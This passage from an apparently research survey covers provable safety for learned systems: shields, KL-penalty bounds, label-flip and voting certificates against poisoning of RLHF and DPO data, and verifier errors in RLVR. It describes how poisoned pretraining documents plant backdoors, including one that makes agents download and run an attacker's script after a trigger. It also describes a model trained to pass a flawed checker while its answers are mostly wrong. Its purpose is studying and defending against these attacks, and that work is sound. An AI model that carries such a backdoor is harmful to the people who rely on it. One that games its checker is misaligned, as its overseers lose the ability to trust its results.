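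The proof depends just as much on how the harm is stated. Suppose the designer forbids only the action "stay". Both states are then safe, because the machine can always return from s1, so the shield permits tampering. An attacker who shows high rewards for "tamper" and "return" can make the machine alternate between them forever. The shield's proof is still correct because the machine never stays in s1, even though it never works either.

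The model of the environment matters as much. Suppose "work" has a 1% chance of moving the machine to s1, and the model leaves this out. Over 100 steps of work, the machine then has a 63% chance of entering s1 at least once, despite the proof that it never will. Storm can handle interval MDPs, which give each transition probability as a range, so a proof can cover every environment within those ranges. If each step of work has at most a 0.01% chance of moving the machine to s1, the chance of entering s1 in 100 steps is below 1%. The designer now needs a budget for errors in the environment model instead of one for errors in the reward. The model must also include the shield itself, because a proof is worthless if it leaves out equipment tampering that can switch the shield off.

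Where some risk is unavoidable, a shield can permit actions whose probability of leading to harm is below a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds, including one where an agent must cross slippery ground beside lava. A single command generates the MDP, and the model checker computes the shield once, before training starts. Generating the MDP is easy because the grid world is a program with known rules, which designers of physical systems don't have.

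Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run, since a learner that takes an independent 1% risk of harm at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of causing harm. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) covers shields that give guarantees on probabilities.

### Whether anyone can write the specification

Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) supports it, arguing that AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, because they may soon be at least as critical. Developers would have to demonstrate that systems above some threshold of risk or capability are safe. The paper also argues that research could plausibly produce safety guarantees for systems that remain competitive with AI that lacks them.

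Nobody can write down the harm formally for an open-ended system. For the two-state machine, "never enter s1" may cover everything that matters. For an assistant that answers questions, the harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do next, and no formal description of that exists. A guarantee may still be worth having if it covers only some harms. A designer can state a rule such as "never send a command to the pump controller" exactly and enforce it with a shield, because the rule concerns only the system's own outputs. But such rules protect only against the harms they list, and a learner under a corrupted reward can end up with harmful behavior that none of them forbids, as the machine that alternates between tampering and returning shows.

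Another objection is that the model of the world will always be wrong somewhere. A proof can address this by using a deliberately cautious model that allows for more than can really happen. This is sound, but it can leave the system with no permitted action. If the model allows even a small chance that "work" leads to s1, then no action in s0 is certain to avoid s1, and a strict shield would have to block them all. A less cautious model needs better evidence about the world, which no proof can supply.

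The work required for formal verification is becoming less of an obstacle. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 verification competition, solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the program. If AI can write good verifiers this quickly, it may also greatly reduce the work of producing models and proofs. It is less clear that AI helps with the specification, because a person still has to judge whether a formal statement captures the harm they had in mind.

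On balance, the case for guarantees is convincing for narrow rules about a system's own actions, and weak for harms that depend on how people respond. Designers could try to cover those harms by training a classifier to recognise harmful outputs and proving that the system never produces anything the classifier would flag. The specification would then be a learned model, trained on labels from human judgements that an attacker or a careless grader can corrupt. The proof would hold whatever the reward was, but bad labels could cause the classifier to miss some harmful outputs, and the proof would not rule those out.

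## Human preference data: bounds from the KL penalty and from counting flipped labels

Human judgements also supply the reward for many language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to these rankings. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An answer whose reward is higher by 2 therefore wins about 88% of comparisons. The developers then train the language model to maximise

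average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model as it was before this training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π gives, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts this formula to write the reward as β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant. It then substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where the constant cancels, and fits the policy directly to the rankings.

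### What the KL penalty guarantees

The formula for the ideal policy leads to a certificate in a few lines. Treat a whole answer as one action and let H be any set of harmful answers to a prompt. The odds of H are the probability of an answer in H divided by the probability of any other answer:

odds(H) = [sum over H of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] / [sum over all other answers of the same terms].

If corruption changes each answer's reward by at most Δ, the numerator grows by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β) and the denominator shrinks by at most the same factor. So

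corrupted odds ≤ exp(2Δ/β) · clean odds.

An attacker reaches this limit by raising the reward of every harmful answer by Δ and lowering every other reward by Δ, so the bound is tight as well as sound. It also covers a whole class of harmful answers, which the exact linear-programming test could not do efficiently. This is possible here because the learner makes only one choice per prompt.

With β = 0.1 and a clean probability of one in a million, the bound gives:

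| Largest change per reward, Δ | Factor on the odds | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.0007% |
| 0.3 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.2 million | 55% |
| 1 | 485 million | 99.8% |

A designer who can tolerate a 1% probability of harm has a certified radius of 0.46. Doubling β doubles the radius but makes the model respond less to correct rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the policy, so Δ only needs to be half the gap between the largest and smallest error. This budget is fixed, whereas the reward sets that Derman and colleagues matched to the KL penalty depend on the policy.

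*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the same bound as a result about privacy. If one record can change any reward by at most Δ, an answer sampled from the ideal policy is differentially private with ε = 2Δ/β. The lemma extends the exponential mechanism, a standard privacy method, to an arbitrary reference policy, but it covers only a single sampled answer. For T answers, the privacy loss can be T times as large, and the probability that at least one is harmful can be up to T times the bound for one.

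### From the ideal policy to a trained model

Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy. Zhang and colleagues show that the exponent in the bound grows by 2c if training, both with and without the corruption, gives every answer a probability within a factor of e^c of its ideal value. With Δ = 0.5 and c = 1, the limit on harm rises from 2.2% to about 16%. But checking the condition requires the ideal probabilities, and computing those means summing over every possible answer.

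The clean probability of harm is also hard to establish. A tester needs about three million sampled answers, none of them harmful, to show with 95% confidence that it is at most one in a million, because (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n falls to 0.05 at about n = 3 million. The samples must come from a model trained on clean rewards, which nobody has if the rewards may already be corrupt. The test also covers only the mix of prompts the tester used. The odds bound carries over to the average harm on a fixed mix of prompts, but a user seeking harmful answers will choose the worst prompt.

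Comparing against the reference policy gives a bound that doesn't require clean rewards. If the developer clips every observed reward to a range of width W before training, then by the same argument the ideal policy's odds of harm are at most exp(W/β) times the reference policy's odds, whatever the rewards are. With W = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is again 22,026. The bound holds even when a grader makes the same mistake on every record, a case that voting and adding noise could not handle. The tester can take the three million samples from the reference model before training on rewards begins.

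The measured KL divergence gives another bound, and this one doesn't assume an ideal policy. If harm has probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained one, then

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

For p = one in a million, a divergence of 0.15 limits q to about 1.7%, while a divergence of 10 allows 76%, so the bound is useful only if training has changed the model very little. Developers can estimate the divergence from a sample of the trained model's answers, but the sample may miss rare answers that contribute a lot to it.

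### Reward errors without a limit

The odds bound gives no guarantee if reward errors can be arbitrarily large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. It proves that some policy then earns an arbitrarily high observed reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

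For example, suppose that under the reference policy the observed reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 15, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.15. A policy that gives answers with rewards above a million once in every 100,000 answers raises the average by the same amount, but its divergence is only 0.0003. If the true value of answers has light tails, a policy this close to the reference can hardly be more useful than the reference, despite its higher average reward.

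This is mainly a failure of usefulness, because the inequality above implies that harmful answers stay about as rare as under the reference policy when the divergence is close to zero. But training may not end at such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the observed reward and the divergence both grow without limit.

Light-tailed errors are safer. When they are also independent of the true value, and that value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and most of the evidence pointed to light tails. They also searched for nonsense that scored highly, but using the best example 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward at a divergence of 13.35. They doubt that errors are independent of true value in practice, because answers with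 large errors may also be bad. Clipping the reward removes the tail, but it can distort the goal when real stakes are heavy-tailed, as with a trading system's profits and losses.

### Flipped labels in DPO

Someone who tampers with preference data usually can't set rewards directly. They can reverse a label so that it favours the worse answer, which makes the number of flipped labels, K, a natural budget. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse this attack on DPO for log-linear policies:

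π_θ(y) is proportional to exp(ψ(y) · θ).

Each answer y has a fixed feature vector ψ(y) of length at most 1, such as the output of a frozen neural network, and training adjusts only the parameter vector θ.

The training loss has one term for each comparison, plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² for moving away from the reference parameters. Let Δψ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, and let m = β · Δψ · (θ − θ_ref) be the margin by which the model agrees with the label. The gradient of the comparison's term is −σ(−m) · βΔψ, and flipping the label changes it to σ(m) · βΔψ. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip adds exactly βΔψ to the gradient, whatever θ is. At a margin of 2, the flip changes the coefficient of βΔψ from about −0.12 to 0.88.

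This turns the attack into a selection problem. Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at the target parameters θ†. The loss is strongly convex, so training on the flipped labels ends at θ† exactly when the gradient there is zero, and the attacker needs a set of labels to flip whose shifts add up to −g†. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, but a certificate only has to show that K shifts can't add up to a vector as long as g†.

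Yang and colleagues give three conditions of this kind. Each one rules out every attack with at most K flips that would bring the length of the gradient at θ† down to a tolerance τ or less:

| Bound | Condition | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | ‖g†‖ − τ > K · B | K vectors of length at most B have a sum of length at most KB |
| Spectral | ‖g†‖ − τ > √K · ‖V‖ | A matrix stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm |
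| Coherence | (‖g†‖ − τ)² > B² · [K + μK(K − 1)] | Vectors that point in different directions add up to less |

B is the length of the longest shift. V is the matrix whose columns are the shifts, and ‖V‖ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts. Since no feature vector is longer than 1, B is at most 2β, and the paper states the norm bound with 2β in place of B.

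Suppose β = 0.1, the target gradient has length 2, the longest shift is 0.2, the coherence is 0.2 and the tolerance is zero. Under the norm bound, an attacker needs at least 2/0.2 = 10 flips, so attacks with up to 9 are excluded. The coherence condition becomes K² + 4K < 500, which holds up to K = 20. If the spectral norm is 1, the spectral bound excludes only attacks with up to 3 flips.

Because μ depends on the most similar pair of shifts in the whole data set, two near-duplicate comparisons are enough to bring μ close to 1 and make the coherence bound no better than the norm bound. In a random subset of 401 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, μ was 0.807, which would reduce the 20 flips in the example to 11. In a subset that the researchers chose for low coherence, μ was 0.263, which would reduce them to 18.

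A simpler test is at least as strong as all three conditions. It adds up the K largest positive components of the shifts along −g†. If the total is less than ‖g†‖ − τ, no K flips can succeed. This is another use of duality, with the direction −g† as the witness. The three conditions limit the length of the sum of the same shifts, and the total cannot exceed that length, so the test certifies whenever any of them does. It requires one pass through the data and a sort. If the shifts in the example have components of at most 0.06 along −g†, the test rules out success with 33 flips.

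### What the experiments tested

Yang and colleagues' experiments on real data were small, with attacks on subsets of 50 and 401 comparisons. They computed features with a frozen language model, DistilBERT. In each trial they first chose 7 or 10 labels to flip, then defined the target as the policy those flips would produce, so a successful attack always existed. These experiments test how well their algorithms find attacks, but provide little evidence of how many flips the certificates exclude for a target that someone fears.

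In a matched test with 50 comparisons, both of their algorithms found all seven flipped labels. The faster one, which adds one flip at a time, took about a seventh of a millisecond. So an attacker may find a good set of flips quickly even though the general problem is NP-hard.

A designer should measure B instead of relying on the formula 2β. With β = 1, the formula implies that no shift is longer than 2, but the longest in the 50-comparison subset was 3.47, so the features must have been longer than the theory assumes. Using 2β for that subset would overstate the number of safe flips by about 70%.

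If training changes a neural network's internal layers, the features change too. Flipping a label then shifts the gradient by an amount that depends on the current parameters, and the loss may have several minima. Yang and colleagues derive the exact shift for any given parameters, but that shift no longer determines the final parameters. Voting over ensembles of DPO-trained language models avoids this problem because it doesn't require analysing the training.

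### Whether excluding one parameter vector is enough

With zero tolerance, the certificates exclude only the exact parameter vector θ†, and not a vector that differs in the tenth decimal place and would do the same harm. Yang and colleagues prove that if the gradient at θ† is small, the trained policy is close to the target. This result helps an attacker, but a certificate requires the converse, that if the trained policy is close to the target, the gradient at θ† is small.

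The converse holds because the curvature of the loss is at most L = λ + ‖V‖²/4. If training ends within a distance ρ of θ†, the gradient at θ† is at most Lρ. Setting the tolerance to Lρ therefore excludes the ball of radius ρ around θ†. In the example, λ = 0.1 and the spectral norm of V is 1, so L = 0.35. Excluding everything within a distance of 1 from θ† reduces the coherence bound from 20 flips to 16.

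Even a ball can miss policies that behave identically. Suppose one feature has the same value for every answer. Its parameter raises all scores equally, so it has no effect on behaviour. No flip can move this parameter, so training leaves it at its reference value. If someone writes the target with this parameter 1,000 higher, then at λ = 0.1 the target gradient gains a component of 100, and the norm bound excludes about 500 flips instead of 9. The certificate is correct, since no number of flips produces those parameters, but 10 flips might still produce the same policy. The designer can avoid this by removing such redundant directions or setting them to their reference values in the target.

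The certificate can also miss policies that are more extreme than the target. If θ† gives a harmful answer 99% of the time, a policy that gives it 99.9% of the time may lie well outside the ball. It is safer to certify the behaviour directly. K flips change the gradient by at most KB, and the loss has curvature of at least λ, so training ends within KB/λ of where it would have ended on clean labels. The log-odds between any two answers then change by at most 2KB/λ. If the clean policy prefers a safe answer to a harmful one by log-odds of 10, about 22,000 to 1, then with λ = 0.1 and B = 0.2 the attacker needs at least three flips to reverse the preference.

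This guarantee covers only two flips because it takes all its curvature from the penalty and none from the data. For RLHF with linear rewards, Zhang and colleagues, in their privacy paper, use the curvature that the data provide. The effect of one flipped label on the log-odds is then inversely proportional to how well the comparisons cover the least-covered direction in feature space. With even coverage, doubling the data halves the effect. K flips have at most K times the effect of one, provided that the reward weights stay within their assumed maximum length B′ throughout. The bound grows like exp(2B′), so raising B′ from 1 to 3 weakens the guarantee 48-fold.

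### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

On a platform that collects feedback from the public, an attacker may be able to add comparisons but not change existing ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies how many comparisons an attacker must add to teach a target policy. It assumes a strong attacker who can write a pair of answers with any chosen difference in features.

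For DPO, the key fact is that an added pair can pull only so hard. If it has margin m at the target, its pull along the line from θ_ref to θ† is m/(1 + e^m). This is never more than 0.278, which it reaches at a margin of about 1.28. A pair with a larger margin already agrees strongly with the target, so it has little left to correct. At θ† the added pairs have to balance the gradient of the clean loss, so

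number of added pairs ≥ (θ† − θ_ref) · g† / 0.278.

A designer with the clean data can compute the right-hand side directly. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound that doesn't use the clean gradient. It treats every clean pair as helping the attacker as much as an added pair could, so it subtracts the number of clean pairs. With λ = 0.1 and a target at distance 10 from the reference, an attacker who writes the whole data set needs about 36 pairs. If there are already 10,000 clean pairs, the lower bound is 36 − 10,000, which is negative and so rules out no attack. Nika and colleagues say that the bound is meaningful only for a distant target or a small data set.

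Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the size of the clean data. The proportional growth appears in the upper bounds, which give a number of pairs that is enough but may not be necessary. Still, the inequality above suggests that the number needed often does grow in proportion, since each clean pair that the target policy gets wrong by a margin of 2 takes more than six added pairs to outweigh.

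A flip is more powerful than an addition because it also removes an honest label. Suppose θ† is again at distance 10 from θ_ref, and the target gradient has length 2 and points along the line from θ_ref to θ†. Ten flips can be enough if their shifts line up with the gradient, but an attacker who can only add pairs needs 72.

Nika and colleagues also compare DPO with RLHF. The further the target is from the reference policy, the more added pairs DPO requires relative to RLHF. This comparison relies on the same lower bound, so it is uninformative for large data sets.

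### An attacker who adapts during training

The attacks above change a fixed data set before training. A system that keeps learning from user feedback faces an attacker who can watch the model and adapt. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) certifies learners in this setting. At each step the learner updates its parameters θ from one new data point. With a fixed probability, that point comes from the attacker, who knows θ and can choose any point in an allowed set. The attacker's problem is then an MDP with state θ, where the goal is to maximise the long-run average of a loss ℓ(θ).

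Weak duality gives a bound for any function φ(θ) that the designer cares to choose:

average loss ≤ the maximum, over θ and the attacker's data point, of E[φ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − φ(θ),

where θ′ is the updated parameter vector. As in potential-based shaping, the φ terms cancel from step to step, so they have no effect on the long-run average. A poor choice of φ gives a loose bound but never a false one.

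Consider a learner that estimates a single reward whose true value is 0. It moves its estimate θ halfway towards each new report. Nine reports in ten are correct, on average, and the attacker sets the rest anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss is θ². If φ(θ) = (4/3)θ² + (2/15)|θ| and θ is positive, the expression for an attacker who reports 1 is

(4/3)(0.25θ² + 0.05θ + 0.025) + (2/15)(0.5θ + 0.05) + θ² − (4/3)θ² − (2/15)θ = 0.04.

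All the terms in θ cancel. Other reports give at most 0.04, and the same holds for negative estimates by symmetry. So no strategy can push the average squared error above 0.04. An attacker who always reports 1 causes exactly that error, so adapting doesn't help the attacker here.

Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions for φ, so a convex program can find the best one for estimating averages and for training linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on pairs of image classes, with the attacker controlling 1% to 5% of the data, and the loss under every attack they tried stayed below the certificate. They also certified a linear reward model that takes features from the language model BERT and was trained to predict helpfulness and correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public data set of rated answers.

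Like a guaranteed return, a limit on average loss only limits how often a harmful policy can appear. In the example, an estimate of 0.5 or more has a loss of at least 0.25, so such an estimate can occur at most 0.04/0.25 = 16% of the time. The theorem allows any loss, so a designer could get a sharper limit by setting the loss to 1 when the parameters are harmful and 0 otherwise. The designer would then have to find a good φ for that loss, but the tractable programs so far cover only squared error and the hinge loss of linear classifiers.

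## Language models: voting certificates and the cost of scale

Most bounds for preference data require features that stay fixed during training, but training a whole language model changes its features. Voting, where each altered record affects at most one model, does not require fixed features. Ghitu and Wicker split the fine-tuning data into shards, train one language model on each, and have the models vote on every token (a word or part of a word). They certify the resulting text for stability (no token changes) and validity (corruption cannot induce a specified harmful text).

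### Moving votes to a harmful token

Suppose 20 models vote on the next token. Fourteen choose a safe token, four choose another harmless token, and two choose a harmful one. Ties go to the safe token. An attacker who wants any change at all moves votes from the safe token to its nearest rival, while an attacker who wants the harmful token moves them there:

| Altered records | Aiming for any change: safe–other | Aiming for harm: safe–harmful |
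|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10–8 | 10–6 |
| 5 | 9–9, safe wins the tie | 9–7 |
| 6 | 8–10, output changes | 8–8, safe wins the tie |
| 7 | 7–11, output changes | 7–9, harmful token wins |

The usual rule, that a lead of 2k + 1 survives k alterations, certifies that four altered records cannot change the output. Because of the tie rule, five can't either. Six can change it but cannot produce the harmful token.

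The difference is larger when the harmless votes are split, as in the earlier example with a "pause" action, and in language they can be split among many harmless ways to say the same thing.

Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds the smallest attack by taking votes from the leading token until it ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on, giving each vote to the harmful token. They present it as the first algorithm to certify validity, although the rule that Wu and colleagues proved for forced actions in COPA gives the same minimum. The paper's closed formula appears to add the harmful token's initial votes to the number of votes moved. In the example, that would give 8, but altering 7 records is enough, so counting the moves directly is safer.

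### From one token to a phrase

Each vote depends on the text written so far. If an attacker can change the third token, the models will vote on the tenth after a different text, and a count taken after the original nine tokens no longer applies. The developer therefore has to certify the tokens in order. For stability, the certified budget of the whole answer is the smallest budget of any token in it. Within that budget the first token stays the same, so the models vote on the second after the same text, and so on to the end.

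For validity, the developer feeds the harmful phrase to the models. To rule out "mix bleach with ammonia", the developer counts the votes for "mix" after the user's question, then the votes for "bleach" after "mix", and so on to the last word. Suppose forcing the four words takes at least 7, 3, 2 and 9 altered records. Ghitu and Wicker again use the smallest number, so they would certify the phrase against only one altered record. This certificate is sound but much weaker than it needs to be. An attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win all four votes, including the one that takes nine records, so eight altered records cannot produce it. Even nine may not be enough, because the same altered shards must win every vote.

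This certificate covers one wording at one position in the answer. If the answer starts with "Certainly" and the harmful phrase follows, the models vote given different preceding text, so the developer needs to count the votes again.

Voting token by token is also slow, since all the models must finish one token before any starts the next. Ghitu and Wicker therefore have each model write several tokens independently, then take a vote on the whole phrases. With five tokens per phrase, validity certification takes about a fifth of the computation, and in tests on two models the guarantees were similar. Longer phrases are riskier because the models word them differently. If 20 models write 20 different safe sentences, two altered models that write the same harmful sentence win the vote.

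### One budget for many prompts

An attacker may need the model to give more than one harmful answer. If a user who receives dangerous cleaning advice asks "Are you sure?", the attack may fail unless the model repeats the advice. This makes the attack harder because the same altered shards have to work for every prompt.

Take five models and three prompts, with one safe and one harmful answer to each:

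| Prompt | Models that already vote for harm | Altering any one of these makes harm win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D, E |
| 2 | D, E | A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C | A, D, E |

Altering one model can break any single prompt, but no model appears in all three rows of the last column, so at least one of the three prompts stays safe.

Ghitu and Wicker find the worst case with a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. One variable per shard records whether the attacker alters it. For each prompt, the program calculates how many votes the harmful token is behind. Altering a model that votes for a leading token narrows the gap by two, because the leader loses a vote and the harmful token gains one. Altering a model that votes for a minor token narrows it by one, and altering a model that already votes for the harmful token has no effect. The solver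 looks for the shards that break the most prompts within the budget, and the certificate is the number of prompts that remain unbroken.

That number doesn't identify which prompts are safe. It's useful against an attacker who needs many harmful answers, but an attacker who needs only one can concentrate on the weakest prompt. The list of prompts is also fixed in advance, but in a real conversation each prompt includes the model's earlier answers.

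### Tests on tool calls and preference data

In Ghitu and Wicker's largest test, a language model had to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on each shard. They counted every valid tool call except the right one as harmful. The median certified radius was 249 altered examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is almost the highest that 500 votes allow.

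The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare this with one model tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it's unclear how much splitting them reduced accuracy.

On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the 500 models ran one after another. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

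The second set of tests used DPO on HH-RLHF, a public data set from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models had 1 to 4 billion parameters and the data formed 20 shards. The target for each prompt was the helpful but unsafe answer in the data. The table gives the share of prompts for which the first token had a certificate:

| Model | Cannot become harmful: 1, 5, 7, 9 altered pairs | Cannot change: 1, 5, 9 altered pairs | Cannot become harmful, multi-turn program: 9 altered pairs |
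|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 100%, 99%, 83%, 55% | 95%, 70%, 46% | 99% |
| Gemma2-2B | 100%, 99%, 66%, 26% | 86%, 45%, 10% | 96% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 100%, 96%, 73%, 39% | 92%, 67%, 23% | 93% |

Validity is easier to certify than stability. With five altered pairs, almost no first token can become the harmful one, but between 30% and 55% of first tokens might change. Certified stability also covers only the start of an answer, on average about six tokens with one altered pair and half a token or less with nine. A run-off, in which the models vote again between the two leading tokens, raises the share of first tokens certified not to change at nine altered pairs to between 42% and 62%.

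The multi-turn figures, which cover batches of 100 prompts that share one budget, are probably too high. In the single-prompt results for Gemma2-2B, seven altered pairs could force the harmful first token on 34% of prompts. If an attacker picks nine of the 20 shards at random and makes their models vote for harm every time, each of these prompts breaks with a probability of at least 78%, based on the possible splits of 20 votes. The attacker should therefore break about 27% of all prompts on average, but the multi-turn certificate allows less than 5%. The results for the other two models conflict in the same way, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right if they describe the same prompts. An error in the program could explain the conflict. As printed, the program lets the attacker gain only from models that already vote for harm, but in the accompanying proof the attacker gains from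 every model except those.

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the models by altering 10% of the preference pairs to make the models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?". On OLMo-1B, the attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the vote. Voting reduced the success rate in all 24 comparisons.

The certificates don't explain this result, because altering 10% of the pairs puts false data in every shard. Part of the reason may be that each shard's model trained for 250 steps, while the single model trained for 5,000, so the shard models had less opportunity to learn anything from the data, including the attack. A single model trained for 250 steps would have been a useful comparison.

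### The arithmetic of more shards

A vote can certify at most about half as many altered records as there are models. Certifying 250 altered records by the usual rule therefore takes at least 501 models, and each answer takes 501 times as much computation as it would with a single model. Running the models in parallel brings the delay back to a fraction of a second but doesn't reduce the computation per answer.

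Fine-tuning an ensemble requires relatively few resources. The 20 DPO models trained for 5,000 steps in total, the same number as the single model they replaced. Each was a small set of adjustments to one shared pretrained model, so storing them takes little memory.

Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge body of text, is harder to split. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. Dividing that text into 500 shards leaves 520 million tokens in each, enough for a model with 26 million parameters. The developer would get 500 very weak models instead of one fairly strong one. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on each shard, with the text repeated 500 times, would take 500 times as much compute, and each model would still see little distinct text.

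Ghitu and Wicker avoid this cost by certifying only the fine-tuning data. All their models start from the same pretrained model, which they assume is clean. If someone has planted a backdoor in it (a harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger), every shard's model starts with that backdoor. The certificates hold only for the prompts that the developer has tried, and the developer doesn't know the trigger. A validity certificate computed on a prompt with the trigger would reveal the backdoor, because the harmful text would already be winning the vote.

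### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*) found that the success of an attack on pretraining depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than the percentage of the text that an attacker controls. Researchers used to describe these attacks by percentage, which suggested that larger training sets would be safer. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and up to 260 billion tokens of text. Their poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

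The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

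Gibberish is a fairly harmless target, and the pretraining experiments did not include the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether such a backdoor survives further training. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that file paths containing a certain company's name call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that operate a computer.

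The 4-billion-parameter model still issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with such a path. The smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability, so ordinary testing would not reveal the backdoor.

This attack used about 500,000 documents, far more than the gibberish attack. With only 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results show that larger models are more vulnerable to the same poison, but don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training text.

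The percentage of poisoned training text does affect a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) mixed larger amounts of random poison into the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The loss grew as a power of the poisoned fraction, and both the exponent and the overall size of the effect increased with model size.

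Because the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as training sets grow, a voting certificate doesn't need more shards to cover that number. Splitting 10 trillion tokens into 500 shards leaves 20 billion in each, enough for models with a billion parameters. But the certificate has to cover as many documents as the attacker can insert, which may be far more than the 250 needed. Publishing 2,500 web pages isn't much harder than publishing 250, and certifying against them takes at least 5,001 models. The developer could put all the pages of a website in the same shard, so that the attacker's budget is measured in websites, which are harder to create in large numbers than pages.

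The same findings suggest that a vote would withstand far more poisoned documents than its certificate guarantees. If it takes about 250 poisoned documents to corrupt each shard's model, corrupting a majority of 251 out of 500 models would take more than 60,000. The guaranteed number is lower because the certificate assumes that one altered document can completely change a model. The tighter certificates of Mohgaonkar and colleagues drop that assumption, but they cover only flipped labels and very wide networks. Mohgaonkar and colleagues name certificates for networks of ordinary width as the next step.

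### One grader for every shard

Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because much of the training data is created during training. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the scores change what the model writes next. One false reward early in training can affect every later record. To keep the voting guarantee, a developer would have to give each shard its own prompts and complete training run, and never let one run learn from another's answers. That would confine the effects of a corrupted prompt or test case to one run, but the runs would normally still share a grader.

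Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study this kind of error in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer, for instance by running code against tests. In their experiment, a small language model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

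They also prove that nobody can detect such errors from the training record alone. Two worlds could have the same checker, with every accepted answer correct in one and some accepted answers wrong in the other. The record consists of prompts, answers, the checker's verdicts and quantities computed from them, and none of these depends on whether an answer is actually correct. Both worlds therefore produce the same records with the same probabilities, and any alarm based on the record would go off equally often in both. More training runs with the same checker, such as one per shard, only add records of the same kind.

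Information from outside the checker helps. Moya and colleagues had a quarter of the accepted answers audited for true correctness and used the results to correct each training update, which raised correctness to 95.2%. Auditing every accepted answer raised it to 97.2%. Their proof that the correction works requires that the audits cover every kind of wrong answer the model produces and that the correction be strong enough to outweigh the false rewards.

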